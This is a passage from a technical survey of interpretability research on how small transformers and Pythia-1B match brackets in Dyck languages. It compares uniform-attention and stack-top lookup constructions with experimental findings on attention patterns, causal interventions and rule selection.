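This is the balance condition. The proof assumes that every value vector is nonzero after its mean is subtracted, and that layer normalization has no small constant in the denominator.

A small imbalance shows why length matters. Suppose attention is uniform, an opening bracket contributes 1 in a direction of its own, and each later pair leaves 0.1 in another direction. For `[` followed by copies of `()`, the normalized sum is:

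| Copies of `()` | 1 | 13 | 224 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the prefix | 3 | 27 | 449 |
| Component that identifies `[` | 1.00 | 0.61 | 0.04 |
| Component left over from the pairs | 0.10 | 0.79 | 1.00 |

At 27 symbols the signal is still easy to read. At 449 symbols it has almost disappeared.

### A solution with uniform attention

The balance condition is also sufficient if the first layer's vectors are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. Wen and colleagues prove this by choosing the values. Each combination of bracket type and depth gets its own direction, such as s₁ for square brackets that open at depth 1 and r₂ for round brackets that open at depth 2. An opening bracket gets a positive value in its direction, and the bracket that closes it gets a negative one, scaled so that the two cancel.

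With uniform attention the scores are all equal, so the two values are exact opposites. For the prefix `[([]`:

| Token | start | `[` | `(` | `[` | `]` |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Value | 0 | s₁ | r₂ | s₃ | −s₃ |
| Sum so far | 0 | s₁ | s₁ + r₂ | s₁ + r₂ + s₃ | s₁ + r₂ |

The average at the last position is (s₁ + r₂)/5, which contains exactly the two brackets still open. The residual connection supplies the current depth, 2, so the network reads off r₂ and predicts `)`. The directions need to encode depth as well as type. Otherwise `[([]` and `([[]` would both leave one round and one square bracket in the average, although the first needs `)` next and the second needs `]`.

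Uneven attention works just as well. After `[()`, only `[` is still open, and both of these settings leave only `[` in the sum:

| | start | `[` | `(` | `)` | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform weights | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | |
| Values | 0 | s₁ | r₂ | −r₂ | 0.25 s₁ |
| Uneven weights | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.2 | |
| Values | 0 | s₁ | r₂ | −3r₂ | 0.1 s₁ |

In the second setting, 80% of the attention goes to two brackets that have no effect on the prediction. Anyone looking only at the attention pattern would probably conclude that `(` matters most.

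The feed-forward network has to do what attention does in the stack-top construction. It has six layers instead of the usual two. The first two identify the open bracket at each depth, the next two select the one at the current depth, and the last two output the probabilities. Wen and colleagues say this design can probably be improved.

The solution also needs a wider network, because the attention output holds the whole stack, not just its top. For Dyck-(8, 10), it needs 80 separate directions, whereas the lookup by Yao and colleagues fetches a type code of three or four bits.

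### The start token and layer normalization

The network has no positional encoding, so its first layer must compute depth from averages alone. As in the generator by Yao and colleagues, one average is the depth divided by the number of tokens, and the other, which comes from the start token, is 1 divided by the number of tokens. Dividing the first by the second gives the depth. After `[(`, the averages are 2/3 and 1/3, so the depth is 2. Without the start token, a network with uniform attention can't distinguish any string from the same string written twice.

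When only one bracket is open after n symbols, the second layer's average is 1/(n + 1) times that bracket's value. Layer normalization restores this average to full size so that, unlike in the bracket counter, the margin between right and wrong answers doesn't shrink as the input gets longer.

The uniform solution works at any length only if normalization acts on the attention output before the residual connection adds the position's own vector. A standard GPT layer adds the residual first, so the solution works there only for limited lengths. After 1,000 symbols, the signal is about a thousandth the size of the vector it is added to, and normalizing the sum can't restore it. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that their sufficiency proof fails for the standard placement, although similar balance conditions remain necessary there.

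### Balance for finite lengths

No training run covers strings of every length, so Wen and colleagues also prove an approximate version. Let P measure the part of the second layer's sum that a correct prediction depends on. If a network is almost optimal on strings of length N, then

‖S‖ ≤ C · P / N

for some constant C. Roughly N/2 pairs fit into such a string, so each may leave only a fraction of order 1/N of the signal before the total drowns it out. The bound also assumes that the second feed-forward network can't magnify small differences without limit. A related result covers training with weight decay, a penalty on large weights, once the penalty is weak enough.

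"Almost optimal" is a very strict requirement. The loss is an average over random strings, but the proof compares two particular strings that may be extremely rare, so the loss must be below (q(1 − q)/k²)ᴺ times a small number, where q is the probability of an opening bracket. The theorem also requires a string length N > 8D. For Dyck-(2, 4) with q = 1/2, this means at least 33 symbols, and the loss would have to be below about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁰. The training strings in the experiments were shorter than 28 symbols. The theorem explains why imbalance should hurt on long strings, but it doesn't guarantee that the trained networks were nearly balanced.

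### The earlier claim about Dyck-2

Yao and colleagues wrote in 2021 that soft attention with masking but no positional encoding had been proved able to handle Dyck-1 but not Dyck-2. This seems to conflict with the uniform solution, which handles two bracket types at any fixed maximum depth.

The proof they cite, by Bhattamishra and colleagues, covers a different family of languages called 𝒟ₙ, which has one type of bracket and a maximum depth of n. 𝒟₂ is therefore Dyck-(1, 2), not Dyck-2. The similar names may explain the confusion.

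The proof also depends on there being no start token. Without one, all positions in an opening run of `(` hold the same vector in every layer, so the network can't detect the depth limit. A start token lets these vectors differ, as it does in the bracket counter.

Li and Cotterell's 2026 impossibility theorem still applies to Dyck-(1, 2) without positional encoding, but it assumes fixed precision, under which the uniform solution's averages eventually round to zero.

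### Lookup without positional encoding

The three-layer generator by Hayakawa and Sato also has no positional encoding, but it looks up the top of the stack and works at unlimited depth. It computes a substitute for position, which it needs to choose the most recent of several brackets at the same depth. The uniform solution doesn't have to make this choice because matched brackets cancel out.

| Generator | Layers | Positional encoding | Width grows with | How it finds the stack top |
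|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yao and colleagues | 2 | i/n | log k | Lookup by depth and position |
| Wen and colleagues | 2 | None | k²D² | Averaging, with matched pairs cancelling |
| Hayakawa and Sato | 3 | None | log k | Lookup by depth and computed position |

Hayakawa and Sato require their generator to match the true next-symbol probabilities as closely as desired, which is a stricter standard than the threshold Yao and colleagues used.

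Their recognizer for Dyck-k has five layers. The first computes the substitute for position. The second and third compute depth and depth plus one, because a closing bracket's depth is one lower than its partner's. In the fourth, each closing bracket attends to the nearest opening bracket at the matching depth and compares their types. The fifth checks that every comparison succeeded and that the final depth is zero.

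Even the start token is not strictly necessary. Hayakawa and Sato construct a seven-layer generator for strings whose first two symbols differ, and it uses that difference to mark the first position. Their nine-layer recognizer is correct with probability at least 1 − 1/k, where k is the number of bracket types, so the bound guarantees nothing when there is only one type. In their training experiments, adding a start token made no noticeable difference.

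Small width is possible because at most one type of closing bracket is legal at a time. In Shuffle-k, where different types may cross, any combination of the k closing brackets can be legal. Hayakawa and Sato prove that a generator's width must then grow at least as fast as k/log k.

### Attention patterns after training

Many solutions exist, but that doesn't show which of them training finds. In 2023, Wen and colleagues trained networks with two layers, one head and 50 values per token on Dyck-(2, 4) strings shorter than 28 symbols. Every network chose the last closing bracket correctly at least 97% of the time. Their second-layer attention usually did not pick out the top of the stack, although Ebrahimi and colleagues had reported such attention in trained networks in 2020.

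Wen and colleagues trained networks from 40 random initialisations and compared their attention patterns on the string `[[[[]]]](((())))`. They measured the difference between two networks by attention variation, the sum of the squared differences between their attention weights, so two networks with identical patterns have a variation of 0.

| Networks | Average variation |
|---|---|
| Standard, with position encoded as a single increasing number | 2.20 |
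| Standard, without positional encoding | 2.27 |
| Fixed minimal first layer | 0.24 |
| Randomly generated attention patterns | 2.85 |

The standard networks' attention patterns differed from one another almost as much as random patterns do. If all of the networks had attended to the stack top, the variation would have been close to zero.

Variation can exceed the random baseline, because random patterns tend to spread their weight over many positions, which keeps the differences between them small. Two patterns that each put all their weight on a single position, never the same one, would score about 30 on these 16 brackets. On incomplete strings, the variation was 11.92 with positional encoding and 14.51 without, because some networks attended mostly to the current position and others mostly to the first. The measure therefore depends on how concentrated the patterns are as well as how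 much they differ.

The networks with a fixed first layer complicate the argument because they learned largely similar attention patterns, even though the theorem applies most directly to them and the balance condition leaves their attention much freedom. Wen and colleagues suggest that the constraint biases training more strongly toward certain solutions. Changing the learning rate or the encoding of bracket and depth did produce visibly different patterns. The absence of stack-top attention in these networks is weak evidence about which solutions training favors, since without positions they couldn't have learned it exactly.

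In further experiments with two or three bracket types, depths of up to 4 or 8, and two or three layers, variation between networks was only 0.05 to 0.23 in the first layer, but 5.1 to 9.3 in the second and about 24 to 26 in the third, compared with 3.33 for random patterns. In the three-layer networks, first-layer attention was close to uniform. This fits the constructions, which all begin by averaging over the prefix.

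Gradient descent can also find value weights and feed-forward weights that work with uniform attention. When Wen and colleagues forced attention to be uniform and trained the other weights, accuracy exceeded 99%. This doesn't show that networks prefer the uniform solution when they are free to learn their attention.

Attention patterns that look meaningful can mislead too. Wen and colleagues trained networks to copy bracket strings, a task that needs no information from other positions because the residual connection can carry each symbol to the output. A one-layer network with over 90% accuracy attended mainly to closing brackets, a pattern irrelevant to copying.

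### Training for balance

The networks did much worse on strings of 400 to 500 symbols, about 16 times the training length. If leftover contributions from matched pairs cause this, penalizing them should help. Putting a balanced string in front of another string doesn't change what may come next, so the network's outputs shouldn't change either. During training, Wen and colleagues put between one and four nested pairs in front of a string s and penalized the squared difference between the network's outputs for s with and without those pairs.

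The penalty reduced the imbalance and improved accuracy on the long strings. Under standard training, networks with more imbalance tended to be less accurate at those lengths. That correlation disappeared in experiments with incomplete strings, but the penalty still helped.

This is better evidence that balance is a useful training target than that it fully explains why networks fail. The penalty also exposes the network to inputs up to eight symbols longer than usual, and a control trained on the longer strings without the penalty would separate the two effects. These networks had a fixed first layer that gave them the correct depth at every length. An ordinary network has to learn to compute depth, and errors in that computation alone can make it fail on long strings.

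### What a single weight matrix can reveal

Wen and colleagues use a theorem about pruning to argue against relying on any one weight matrix, even though weights might seem more informative than attention patterns. Pruning here means setting some weights to zero and leaving the rest unchanged.

With high probability, pruning can turn a random transformer with 4L layers into a close approximation of any given target transformer with L layers and bounded weights, if the random one is somewhat wider. The idea comes from the lottery ticket hypothesis, which says that large random networks contain small subnetworks that are already good starting points for a task. In the proof, two random layers imitate each layer of the target, and pruning makes the other 2L layers approximately copy their input.

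The copying layers can sit anywhere in the stack. Given any one matrix in the random transformer and two targets of the same size that compute entirely different functions, you can prune the random transformer into either target while using that matrix's layer only for copying. The matrix then looks the same in both cases, so you can't tell from it which function the whole network computes.

The theorem is weaker evidence about real networks than the experiments on attention. It proves that such pairs of networks exist, not that training produces them. The proof also relies on differences between the two networks in layers that the observer doesn't examine. Someone who examined every matrix would eventually reach the layers that perform the computation.

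### Reading the parts together

Wen and colleagues use "myopic" for methods that examine individual attention patterns or weight matrices in isolation. They explicitly exempt work that traces a circuit through several components, and say that interpretable attention patterns can still emerge. The word "uninterpretable" in their title therefore refers only to the limits of myopic methods.

In the uniform solution, the attention pattern reveals nothing about brackets, but the values for matching brackets are opposites. Together, the pattern and the values explain how the network works. The Redwood Research team used the same two kinds of evidence to identify the counting head in its trained network.

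An intervention could also distinguish a network that cancels pairs from one that looks up the stack top. In `()[()`, the first pair is at the same depth as the stack top, `[`. Suppose an experimenter deletes only the first `)` from the second layer's weighted sum. In a cancelling network, this leaves the first `(` uncancelled, so round and square brackets both appear to be open at depth 1, and the prediction may change. Deleting the whole pair should restore the original prediction. In a network that attends almost entirely to `[`, neither deletion should make much difference.

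## Whether trained models attend to the last open bracket

Stack-top attention turned up in trained networks a year before Yao and colleagues published a construction that uses it. Ebrahimi, Gelda and Zhang (2020), in *How Can Self-Attention Networks Recognize Dyck-n Languages?*, trained two-layer transformers with four heads per layer on Dyck-1 to Dyck-4, using 32,000 strings of 2 to 50 symbols for each language. As in the counting experiments by Bhattamishra and colleagues, a test string counted as correct only if the network predicted all the legal next symbols at every position. One version of the network received an extra start symbol before each string, and the other did not. The percentages of correct strings were:

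| Network | Dyck-2, 76–100 symbols | Dyck-2, 102–126 | Dyck-4, 76–100 | Dyck-4, 102–126 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer with start symbol | 93.3 | 58.8 | 93.8 | 72.4 |
| Transformer without it | 14.5 | under 1 | 42.9 | 9.1 |
| LSTM without it | 88.3 | 73.2 | 78.9 | 60.2 |

The transformers did better with more bracket types, while the LSTMs did worse. Ebrahimi and colleagues point out that many training strings for the larger languages contain only some of the bracket types, so those strings are also examples of smaller languages. This seems to help transformers but not LSTMs.

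To compare attention with a stack, they called a string compatible if, at every closing bracket that left something on the stack, at least one second-layer head gave its highest weight to the bracket on top of the stack. With the start symbol, all strings of the training lengths were compatible, and so were many longer ones. The test is lenient because only one of the four heads has to match at each of these brackets, and its highest weight can be well below half.

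Without the start symbol, almost no Dyck-2 strings were compatible, even at lengths of 40 to 50, where the network's accuracy was nearly perfect. So the first report of stack-top attention included a network that solved the task at its training lengths without stack-top attention.

Ebrahimi and colleagues think the start symbol helps because it represents an empty stack, giving the network something to attend to when no bracket is open. The depth-matching construction suggests another reason, since it needs the start symbol to turn an average into a depth. The experiment can't separate the two explanations.

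### Blocking one attention link

Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) give stronger evidence in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*. They trained two-layer networks with one head per layer on Dyck-(20, 10) and on four harder languages with up to 40 bracket types and depths up to 18. They measured long-distance accuracy, which counts only closing brackets at least 10 positions after their matching opening brackets. It was at least 98.2% for every network size on Dyck-(20, 10) and above 99.8% on the harder languages.

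At closing brackets, the second layer put about 98% to 99.7% of its attention on the stack top, compared with less than 2% under uniform attention. In the network tracked through training, this pattern was stable by step 5,000 of 500,000.

They then masked the link to the stack top, which forces the attention onto other positions. On the harder languages, long-distance accuracy fell by an average of 96.7 percentage points, to between 2% and 5%. That is about what a network would get by guessing among 20, 30 or 40 types of closing bracket.

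Blocking a random link lowered accuracy by only 0.014, and even this drop may come from blocking the link to the stack top by chance. If the random choice could include that link, it would have been blocked about 1.3% to 1.7% of the time, which is enough to explain the drop.

Sharma and colleagues also tested when the bracket type reaches the position making the prediction. They changed the type of an opening bracket so that the network predicted the wrong partner for it, then copied vectors from the original run into the altered one at the predicting position. Vectors from before the second layer's attention never restored the right answer, and vectors from after it always did. As they note, the second result was inevitable, because everything after that attention step works on each position separately. But the first result shows that the type of the stack top had not reached this position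 before the second layer's attention moved it there.

### Depth before and after the lookup

Sharma and colleagues also trained probes to read depth from the final layer's output vectors. The predictions correlated with the true depth at 0.67. When they removed the probe's direction from those vectors, long-distance accuracy barely changed, so they concluded that the network encodes depth but doesn't use it for prediction.

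The depth-matching construction suggests a narrower conclusion. It uses depth to find the last open bracket, and it has already found it by the final layer's output. At that point, depth still determines whether another opening bracket is legal, but it no longer affects which closing bracket is correct. Long-distance accuracy measures only the choice of closing bracket, so this intervention would not lower it in a network that followed the construction exactly.

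The second layer's queries and keys are a better place to test for depth. Sharma and colleagues projected the probe directions into those vectors, removed them and recomputed the attention. The share of attention on the stack top fell by 0.78 when they removed 8 dimensions, by 0.82 when they removed 16 and by 0.89 when they removed 32. They take this as a sign that the attention step uses the decoded information.

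| Step in the construction | Result in the trained networks |
|---|---|
| The first layer averages over the prefix | First-layer attention is broad |
| The second layer's queries and keys contain the depth | Removing probe directions from them destroys most stack-top attention |
| The second layer attends to the stack top | At least 98% of attention goes there |
| The fetched type determines the closing bracket | Blocking the link reduces accuracy to about chance |
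| After the lookup, depth doesn't affect the type of closing bracket | Removing depth directions from the final vectors has almost no effect |

The second row has the weakest support. The paper doesn't compare this test with removing random directions, even though removing 8 random dimensions from the final vectors cut accuracy by 0.485. It also doesn't specify which probe supplied the directions. A depth probe fits only one direction, so a space of 8 or more dimensions probably comes from a probe that predicts how far apart two brackets are in the tree of nested pairs.

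The paper's claim about new kinds of strings needs a similar qualification. The probes became much less accurate on longer and deeper strings, while stack-top attention stayed almost perfect. But those strings were new only to the probes, since the networks had trained on strings of up to 512 symbols with depths of up to 10. The result therefore doesn't show that stack-top attention stays accurate on strings beyond the networks' training range.

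One network reached similar accuracy but didn't fit the construction at all. Its specialized attention was in the first layer, where it can't have matched depths because no earlier layer had computed them. Sharma and colleagues leave open how it worked.

They found a similar dependence on one link in a small language task. Four networks had to choose the verb form that agreed with a sentence's subject, with up to three distracting nouns in between. Blocking the second layer's link to the subject reduced accuracy to chance in three networks, while the fourth also used its first layer. Each sentence had only one subject, so this task tests retrieval rather than nesting.

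### What the keys and queries encode

Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues used the depth-matching construction as a guide in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*. They trained two-layer networks, with one head per layer and 32 values per token, on 200,000 strings of Dyck-(20, 10). They then plotted the keys and queries along the few directions that account for most of their variation.

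The first layer attended broadly and gave opening and closing brackets opposite values, as the construction does, but it also gave extra weight to the first token. The construction needs two heads in this layer, one to compute depth divided by position i and one to compute 1/i, so the extra weight may let a single head compute both. The values also encoded each bracket's position and type, which are irrelevant to depth. Friedman and colleagues say this might mean the network also runs some other algorithm.

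The second layer gave most of its attention to the stack top. The direction of its key and query vectors encoded depth, as the angle does in the published construction. Their length increased with position, whereas the construction adds position to the score as a separate term. Both methods favour the most recent of several brackets at the same depth.

The trained network's keys and queries also had a component that the construction lacks, with opposite signs at odd and even depths. Every bracket changes the depth by one, so the depth is odd exactly when the number of brackets so far is odd. A network with learned positional encodings can therefore compute whether the depth is odd or even from the position alone. This helps to separate neighbouring depths, which have the most similar angles. Consistent with this, when the network predicted the wrong bracket on strings deeper than those in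 training, its attention often went to a depth two above or below the right one.

### Simplified versions of a trained network

A plot of a few directions is a simplification, and Friedman and colleagues mainly wanted to test whether such simplifications remain accurate on new data. They simplified their networks in three ways: keeping only the leading directions of the second layer's keys and queries, replacing each key and query with the centre of a cluster of similar ones, or putting all the attention on the highest-scoring position.

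With only four directions, the simplified network made almost the same predictions as the original on strings whose sequence of opening and closing brackets had occurred in training. On new sequences, the original was still almost perfect, but the simplified version often disagreed with it. A version with eight directions did badly at depths 11 and 12, just beyond the training limit, while the original often succeeded there. Clustering produced similar gaps between the simplified and original networks.

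The construction is therefore a good first description of these networks, but it matches them most closely on familiar strings. Directions that account for little of the variation in the training data still matter on harder inputs, and someone who checked the simplified account only on ordinary test strings would have missed this.

Models changed to put all their attention on one position matched the originals on every test set except the one with deeper strings, where they were slightly more accurate. On the deeper strings, the originals sometimes gave the right bracket the highest weight but spread too much attention over others.

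This result also helps to interpret the blocked link. Blocking attention to the last open bracket would break a network that looks up that bracket, but it would also break one that cancels matched pairs, because the average would lose the only unmatched bracket at the current depth. A high attention weight on the last open bracket doesn't rule out cancelling either, since a position with a small weight can have a large value. But a cancelling network needs both halves of every pair, so it would fail if all its attention went to one position. The networks trained by Friedman and colleagues kept working under that condition, so they look up the bracket instead of cancelling pairs. Sharma and colleagues' networks probably do the same, since they are similar.

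Friedman and colleagues repeated the experiment with four-layer networks that predict the next character of Java code. Simplified attention heads agreed less with the originals on unfamiliar programming languages, and the gap was larger for closing brackets and repeated names than for spaces and keywords. The researchers found no clear gap on Java code with deeper nesting, possibly because the surrounding code gives other clues to which bracket comes next.

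### Bracket matching in a billion-parameter language model

The bracket networks above were trained only on brackets. In *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) studied Pythia-1B, an open language model with about a billion parameters, trained on a large collection of text and source code. Singular learning theory describes how freely a network's weights can vary without changing what the network computes. Ji and colleagues wanted to know whether the model depends most on the components whose weights have the least freedom, so they first needed a circuit identified by other means.

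They gave the model strings from Dyck-(2, 10) and Dyck-(4, 16) after the prefix "Brackets:". With four bracket types, the model's top prediction was correct at only 59.5% of the positions where a closing bracket came next. This figure understates its ability, because 77% of its errors were opening brackets, which are legal at most of these positions. Among the four closing brackets, it ranked the correct one first 86% of the time.

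Pythia-1B has 16 layers, each with eight heads and a feed-forward step, which makes 144 components. Ji and colleagues removed and restored components, traced their effects on one another, and assigned 26 of them to five stages. Layer numbers start at 0:

| Role | Components | Effect of intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Encode the current symbol | Layer 0: feed-forward step and all eight heads | Setting the eight heads' output to zero halves the model's preference for the right closing bracket over a wrong one |
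| Update the stack | Feed-forward steps in layers 1–5; three heads in layers 1 and 2 | Removing the stack directions cuts accuracy from 61.4% to 14.8% |
| Read the required type | Three heads in layer 7, one in layer 9, one in layer 14 | Removing the answer directions from the layer-14 head costs 8.2 percentage points |
| Choose the closing bracket | Feed-forward step in layer 11 | Removing the answer directions costs 8.4 points |
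| Adjust the final prediction | Feed-forward steps in layers 13–15 | Removing the answer directions from any one of them adds 2.5 to 2.8 points |

The stack directions are a 24-dimensional space that encodes which slots of the stack are full and which bracket type each contains. The answer directions are a three-dimensional space that separates the four closing brackets. Removing the answer directions from all 15 components that write to them lowered accuracy to 39.3%. Using random spaces of the same size instead had little effect in either test, leaving accuracy between 58.4% and 62.6%.

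The stack code looks more like the uniform-attention solution than the depth-matching construction. It is a sum of separate contributions from each open bracket, determined by the bracket's type and its place in the stack, and the average in the uniform solution has the same form. But this resemblance doesn't show that Pythia-1B cancels matched pairs, and the fitted code accounts for only 8% to 13% of the variance of the model's vectors in the three layers examined.

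The later heads perform some lookup. In the layer-14 head, the matching opening bracket received 18% of the attention on average and had the highest weight in about 18% of cases. When Ji and colleagues replaced the key at that bracket with one from a bracket of a different type, its share of the attention fell to 6%. So the head responds to the bracket's content, but 18% is far below the 98% in the two-layer networks.

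The heads' roles are also less clearly divided than they appear in the table. The main text and the appendix list different sets of heads for reading the bracket type, one with five heads and the other with eleven. With two bracket types, one layer-7 head contributed most at training step 1,000 and a second at step 3,000, and a third was the only one of the three still helping at the end. On ordinary text containing brackets, removing the stack directions reduced accuracy from 83.6% to 58.2%. This suggests that the model also uses them outside the artificial task, but the test had only 177 closing brackets.

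Ji and colleagues' probes also show why decoding depth proves little. With two bracket types, a probe on an early layer explained 86% of the variance in depth before training began, when the weights were random and the model could not have learned to track depth. Attention with random weights probably spreads over the prefix, and an average over the prefix contains information about bracket counts. In contrast, the distance back to the stack top became decodable only during training, with the variance explained rising from 3% to 68%.

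### Why the small networks disagree

Wen and colleagues trained two-layer networks much like those of Sharma and colleagues, but found that most second-layer attention patterns did not pick out the stack top. The experiments differ in many ways at once:

| | Ebrahimi and colleagues | Friedman and colleagues | Sharma and colleagues | Wen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention to stack top | Yes, with a start symbol | Yes | Yes, with one exception | Usually not |
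| Bracket types | 1–4 | 20 | 20–40 | 2–3 |
| Maximum depth | No set limit | 10 | 10–18 | 4–8 |
| Length of training strings | 2–50 | Up to 512 | Up to 512 for Dyck-(20, 10) | Under 28 |
| Values per token | 256 | 32 | 16–64 | 50 or 200 |
| Heads per layer | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Training steps | Not given | 100,000 | 150,000–500,000 | Until convergence |
| Positional encoding | None mentioned | Learned | Learned | Single increasing number, or none |
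| Normalization | After adding the residual | One per layer | After adding the residual | After adding the residual, or before |
| Measure | Position with the highest weight in any head | Plots of keys and queries; simplified versions | Share of attention; blocked links | Attention maps; differences between networks |

The disagreement may come partly from how the papers measured attention. A head that gives the stack top 40% of its attention and spreads the rest widely would pass Ebrahimi and colleagues' test, but its attention map would look disorderly. Wen and colleagues' measure of variation also includes opening brackets, which make up half of their main test string, while Sharma and colleagues measured attention only at closing brackets. At an opening bracket, the residual connection already carries the type of the stack top, so attention there can vary without affecting the prediction.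 These differences can't explain the whole disagreement, because the maps published by Wen and colleagues often show little attention on the stack top at closing brackets too.

There is some evidence against several of the other differences as causes. The start symbol mattered in 2020, but Wen and colleagues used one and still found irregular patterns. The patterns also appeared with and without positional encoding, with both placements of normalization, and with two or three bracket types at depths of up to 4 or 8. Wen and colleagues did not try learned positional encodings, which both Friedman and colleagues and Sharma and colleagues used. These encodings remain a plausible cause because they make it easy to separate odd from even depths.

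Attention to the last open bracket doesn't seem to need long training, since it was already in place by step 5,000 in Sharma and colleagues' experiment. Some other abilities appear much later. In *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers*, Murty, Sharma and colleagues (2023) trained networks with 2 to 10 layers on Dyck-(20, 10) for 400,000 steps. Accuracy on new sequences of opening and closing brackets kept improving long after accuracy on familiar data had levelled off. Concentrated attention also doesn't guarantee good generalization. In two English grammar tasks, Murty and colleagues found that the shallowest networks learned the most concentrated attention but never generalized to new sentence structures.

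The length of the training strings seems a better explanation. Each pair that cancels imperfectly leaves a small error, and these errors add up. A string of 27 symbols can contain at most 13 pairs, while one of 500 can contain almost 250, which puts much more pressure on the network to ignore closed brackets altogether. None of these experiments varied training length while holding everything else fixed.

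Network width could matter for a similar reason. The uniform solution needs a separate direction for every combination of bracket type and depth:

| Language | Directions needed | Values per token |
|---|---|---|
| Dyck-(2, 4), Wen and colleagues | 8 | 50 or 200 |
| Dyck-(20, 10), Friedman and colleagues | 200 | 32 |
| Dyck-(40, 18), Sharma and colleagues | 720 | 64 |

The exact uniform solution fits easily into the networks Wen and colleagues trained, but not into the others. By contrast, a lookup only has to fetch the type of one bracket. Narrow networks might still fit an approximate version of the uniform solution by using directions that overlap slightly. But width can't be the only cause, because Ebrahimi and colleagues' networks had 256 values per token and at most 50 combinations to store for Dyck-2, yet they learned stack-top attention when they had a start symbol.

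It is also unclear how often training produces each pattern. Wen and colleagues used 40 random initializations for their main comparison. Sharma and colleagues trained only about a dozen networks, spread over five languages and three widths, yet one of them behaved differently. Larger samples are practical for networks this small. *Post-Norm can Resharpen Attention* (2025) reports training 100 two-layer networks on bounded Dyck languages.

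## Which rule training picks when the data fit several

The small networks in the last section agreed on which bracket comes next but differed in how they found it. Training data can also leave the right answer itself open. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, set up such a case for recognizers with one type of bracket. Two rules fit their training data perfectly:

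- Equal-Count accepts a string if it has as many opening brackets as closing ones.
- Nested accepts a string only if it belongs to Dyck-1, which also requires that no prefix contain more closing brackets than opening ones.

The rules give different labels only to strings such as `))((`, which have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but in the wrong order. Li and colleagues withheld all such strings from training. Half of the training strings were properly nested and the other half had unequal counts, so both rules fit all the training data. After training, each network classified 1,000 of the withheld strings. A network following Nested would reject all of them, and one following Equal-Count would accept them all. The share a network rejects, its rejection rate, shows which rule it is closer to.

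### The two rules as constructions

The two-layer counting network implements Nested by checking that the final balance divided by the length, Bₙ/n, and the average error over all prefixes, tₙ, are both zero. Equal-Count requires only that Bₙ/n be zero, so the network can implement it without anything after the first attention step. This leaves three of the six nonzero weights.

| String | Used in training | Bₙ/n | tₙ | Equal-Count | Nested |
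|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `(())` | Yes | 0 | 0 | Accept | Accept |
| `()))` | Yes | −1/2 | 5/24 | Reject | Reject |
| `))((` | No | 0 | 7/12 | Accept | Reject |

Every training string with a positive tₙ also has a nonzero balance, so the second half of the network never changes an answer during training.

The same division appears in C-RASP, a small programming language whose programs count symbols and compare the counts. *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (2024) gives a seven-line C-RASP program for Dyck-1, and Equal-Count needs only three of those lines. Nested also has to count the positions where one count exceeds another, so it needs one count inside another. *Knee-Deep in C-RASP* (Yang, Cadilhac and Chiang, 2025) proves that each level of counting corresponds to one transformer layer in networks that have no positional encodings and use fixed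 precision outside attention. One level is not enough for Nested, because `()()` and `)(()` have the same counts and the same last bracket.

Equal-Count also relies on a stronger signal. In a string of 40 brackets with unequal counts, the balance Bₙ is at least 2 in absolute value, so |Bₙ/n| is at least 1/20. The average error used to detect a withheld string of that length can be as small as 1/1,560.

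Equal-Count therefore needs fewer weights, fewer layers and less precision. If training always found the smaller construction, every network would learn it.

### What 270 networks learned

Li and colleagues trained 270 classifiers with future masking and 64 values per token. They used one, two or three layers, two or four heads per layer, and weight decay of 0, 0.001 or 0.01. They trained each combination from five random initializations, with three data orderings for each. The training set had 200,000 strings of 2 to 40 brackets, and each classifier went through it five times. Every classifier reached at least 99% accuracy on new strings of the kinds used in training.

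| Layers | Networks | Rejected no withheld strings | Judged them by their first bracket | Rejected at least 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 61 | 18 | 0 |
| 2 | 90 | 0 | 0 | 15 |
| 3 | 90 | 5 | 0 | 13 |

About 24% of the networks followed Equal-Count exactly and 10% came close to Nested, but only three rejected every withheld string. Li and colleagues conclude that networks adopt one rule or another instead of lying on a continuum. Their conclusion describes the extremes better than the whole population, since 158 of the 270 networks fit none of the last three columns. Under a looser test, 53% settled at a rejection rate of at most 20% or at least 80%.

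The number of layers had a large but inconsistent effect. Two-layer networks tended toward Nested, and only 2% of them rejected fewer than a fifth of the withheld strings. Three-layer networks varied much more, and 20 of the 90 rejected less than a tenth. Weight decay pushed one-layer and three-layer networks toward Equal-Count but two-layer networks toward Nested. The number of heads made no significant difference. LSTMs trained on the same task all rejected more than 60% of the withheld strings.

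Chance also mattered, since changing only the initialization or only the order of the data, with all other settings fixed, sometimes moved the rejection rate by more than 90 percentage points. The constructions prove that a two-layer network can implement both rules, but they don't let us predict which one a particular training run will produce. A guarantee that transformers can learn such rules from examples wouldn't let us predict this either. *From Expressivity to Sample Complexity* (Rizvi-Martel, Bhattamishra and colleagues, 2026) derives such a guarantee, but it limits errors only on strings like those in training, where both rules are perfect.

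In the one-layer results, training may not have found a solution that follows Nested, though one exists for strings of at most 40 brackets. A wide enough one-layer network with positional encodings can collect the positions of all the closing brackets in its attention step, then check each prefix with a separate hidden unit in its feed-forward step. The theorem about counting levels rules out Nested in a single layer only for networks without positional encodings. These networks must have had information about position, because 18 of them judged strings by their first bracket. The lower bound on one-layer networks by Bhattamishra and colleagues doesn't rule out Nested here either, because its proof uses two bracket types.

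### Rules between the two

The 18 networks that judged strings by their first bracket all had one layer and no weight decay. They accepted withheld strings that start with `(` and rejected those that start with `)`. This rule would misclassify half of the invalid familiar strings, yet the networks classified familiar strings almost perfectly. Li and colleagues suggest that these networks kept a mechanism from early in training and suppress it on familiar strings but not on new ones. In support, they note that other one-layer networks often passed through a phase with the same rejection rate, about 55%.

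A simpler explanation is that the network learned the rule "accept if the counts are equal and the first bracket is an opening one", which also fits all the training data. Withheld strings always have equal counts, so under this rule only the first bracket affects the answer, and the network doesn't need to suppress anything. Two heads in the Redwood Research network computed exactly this combined test.

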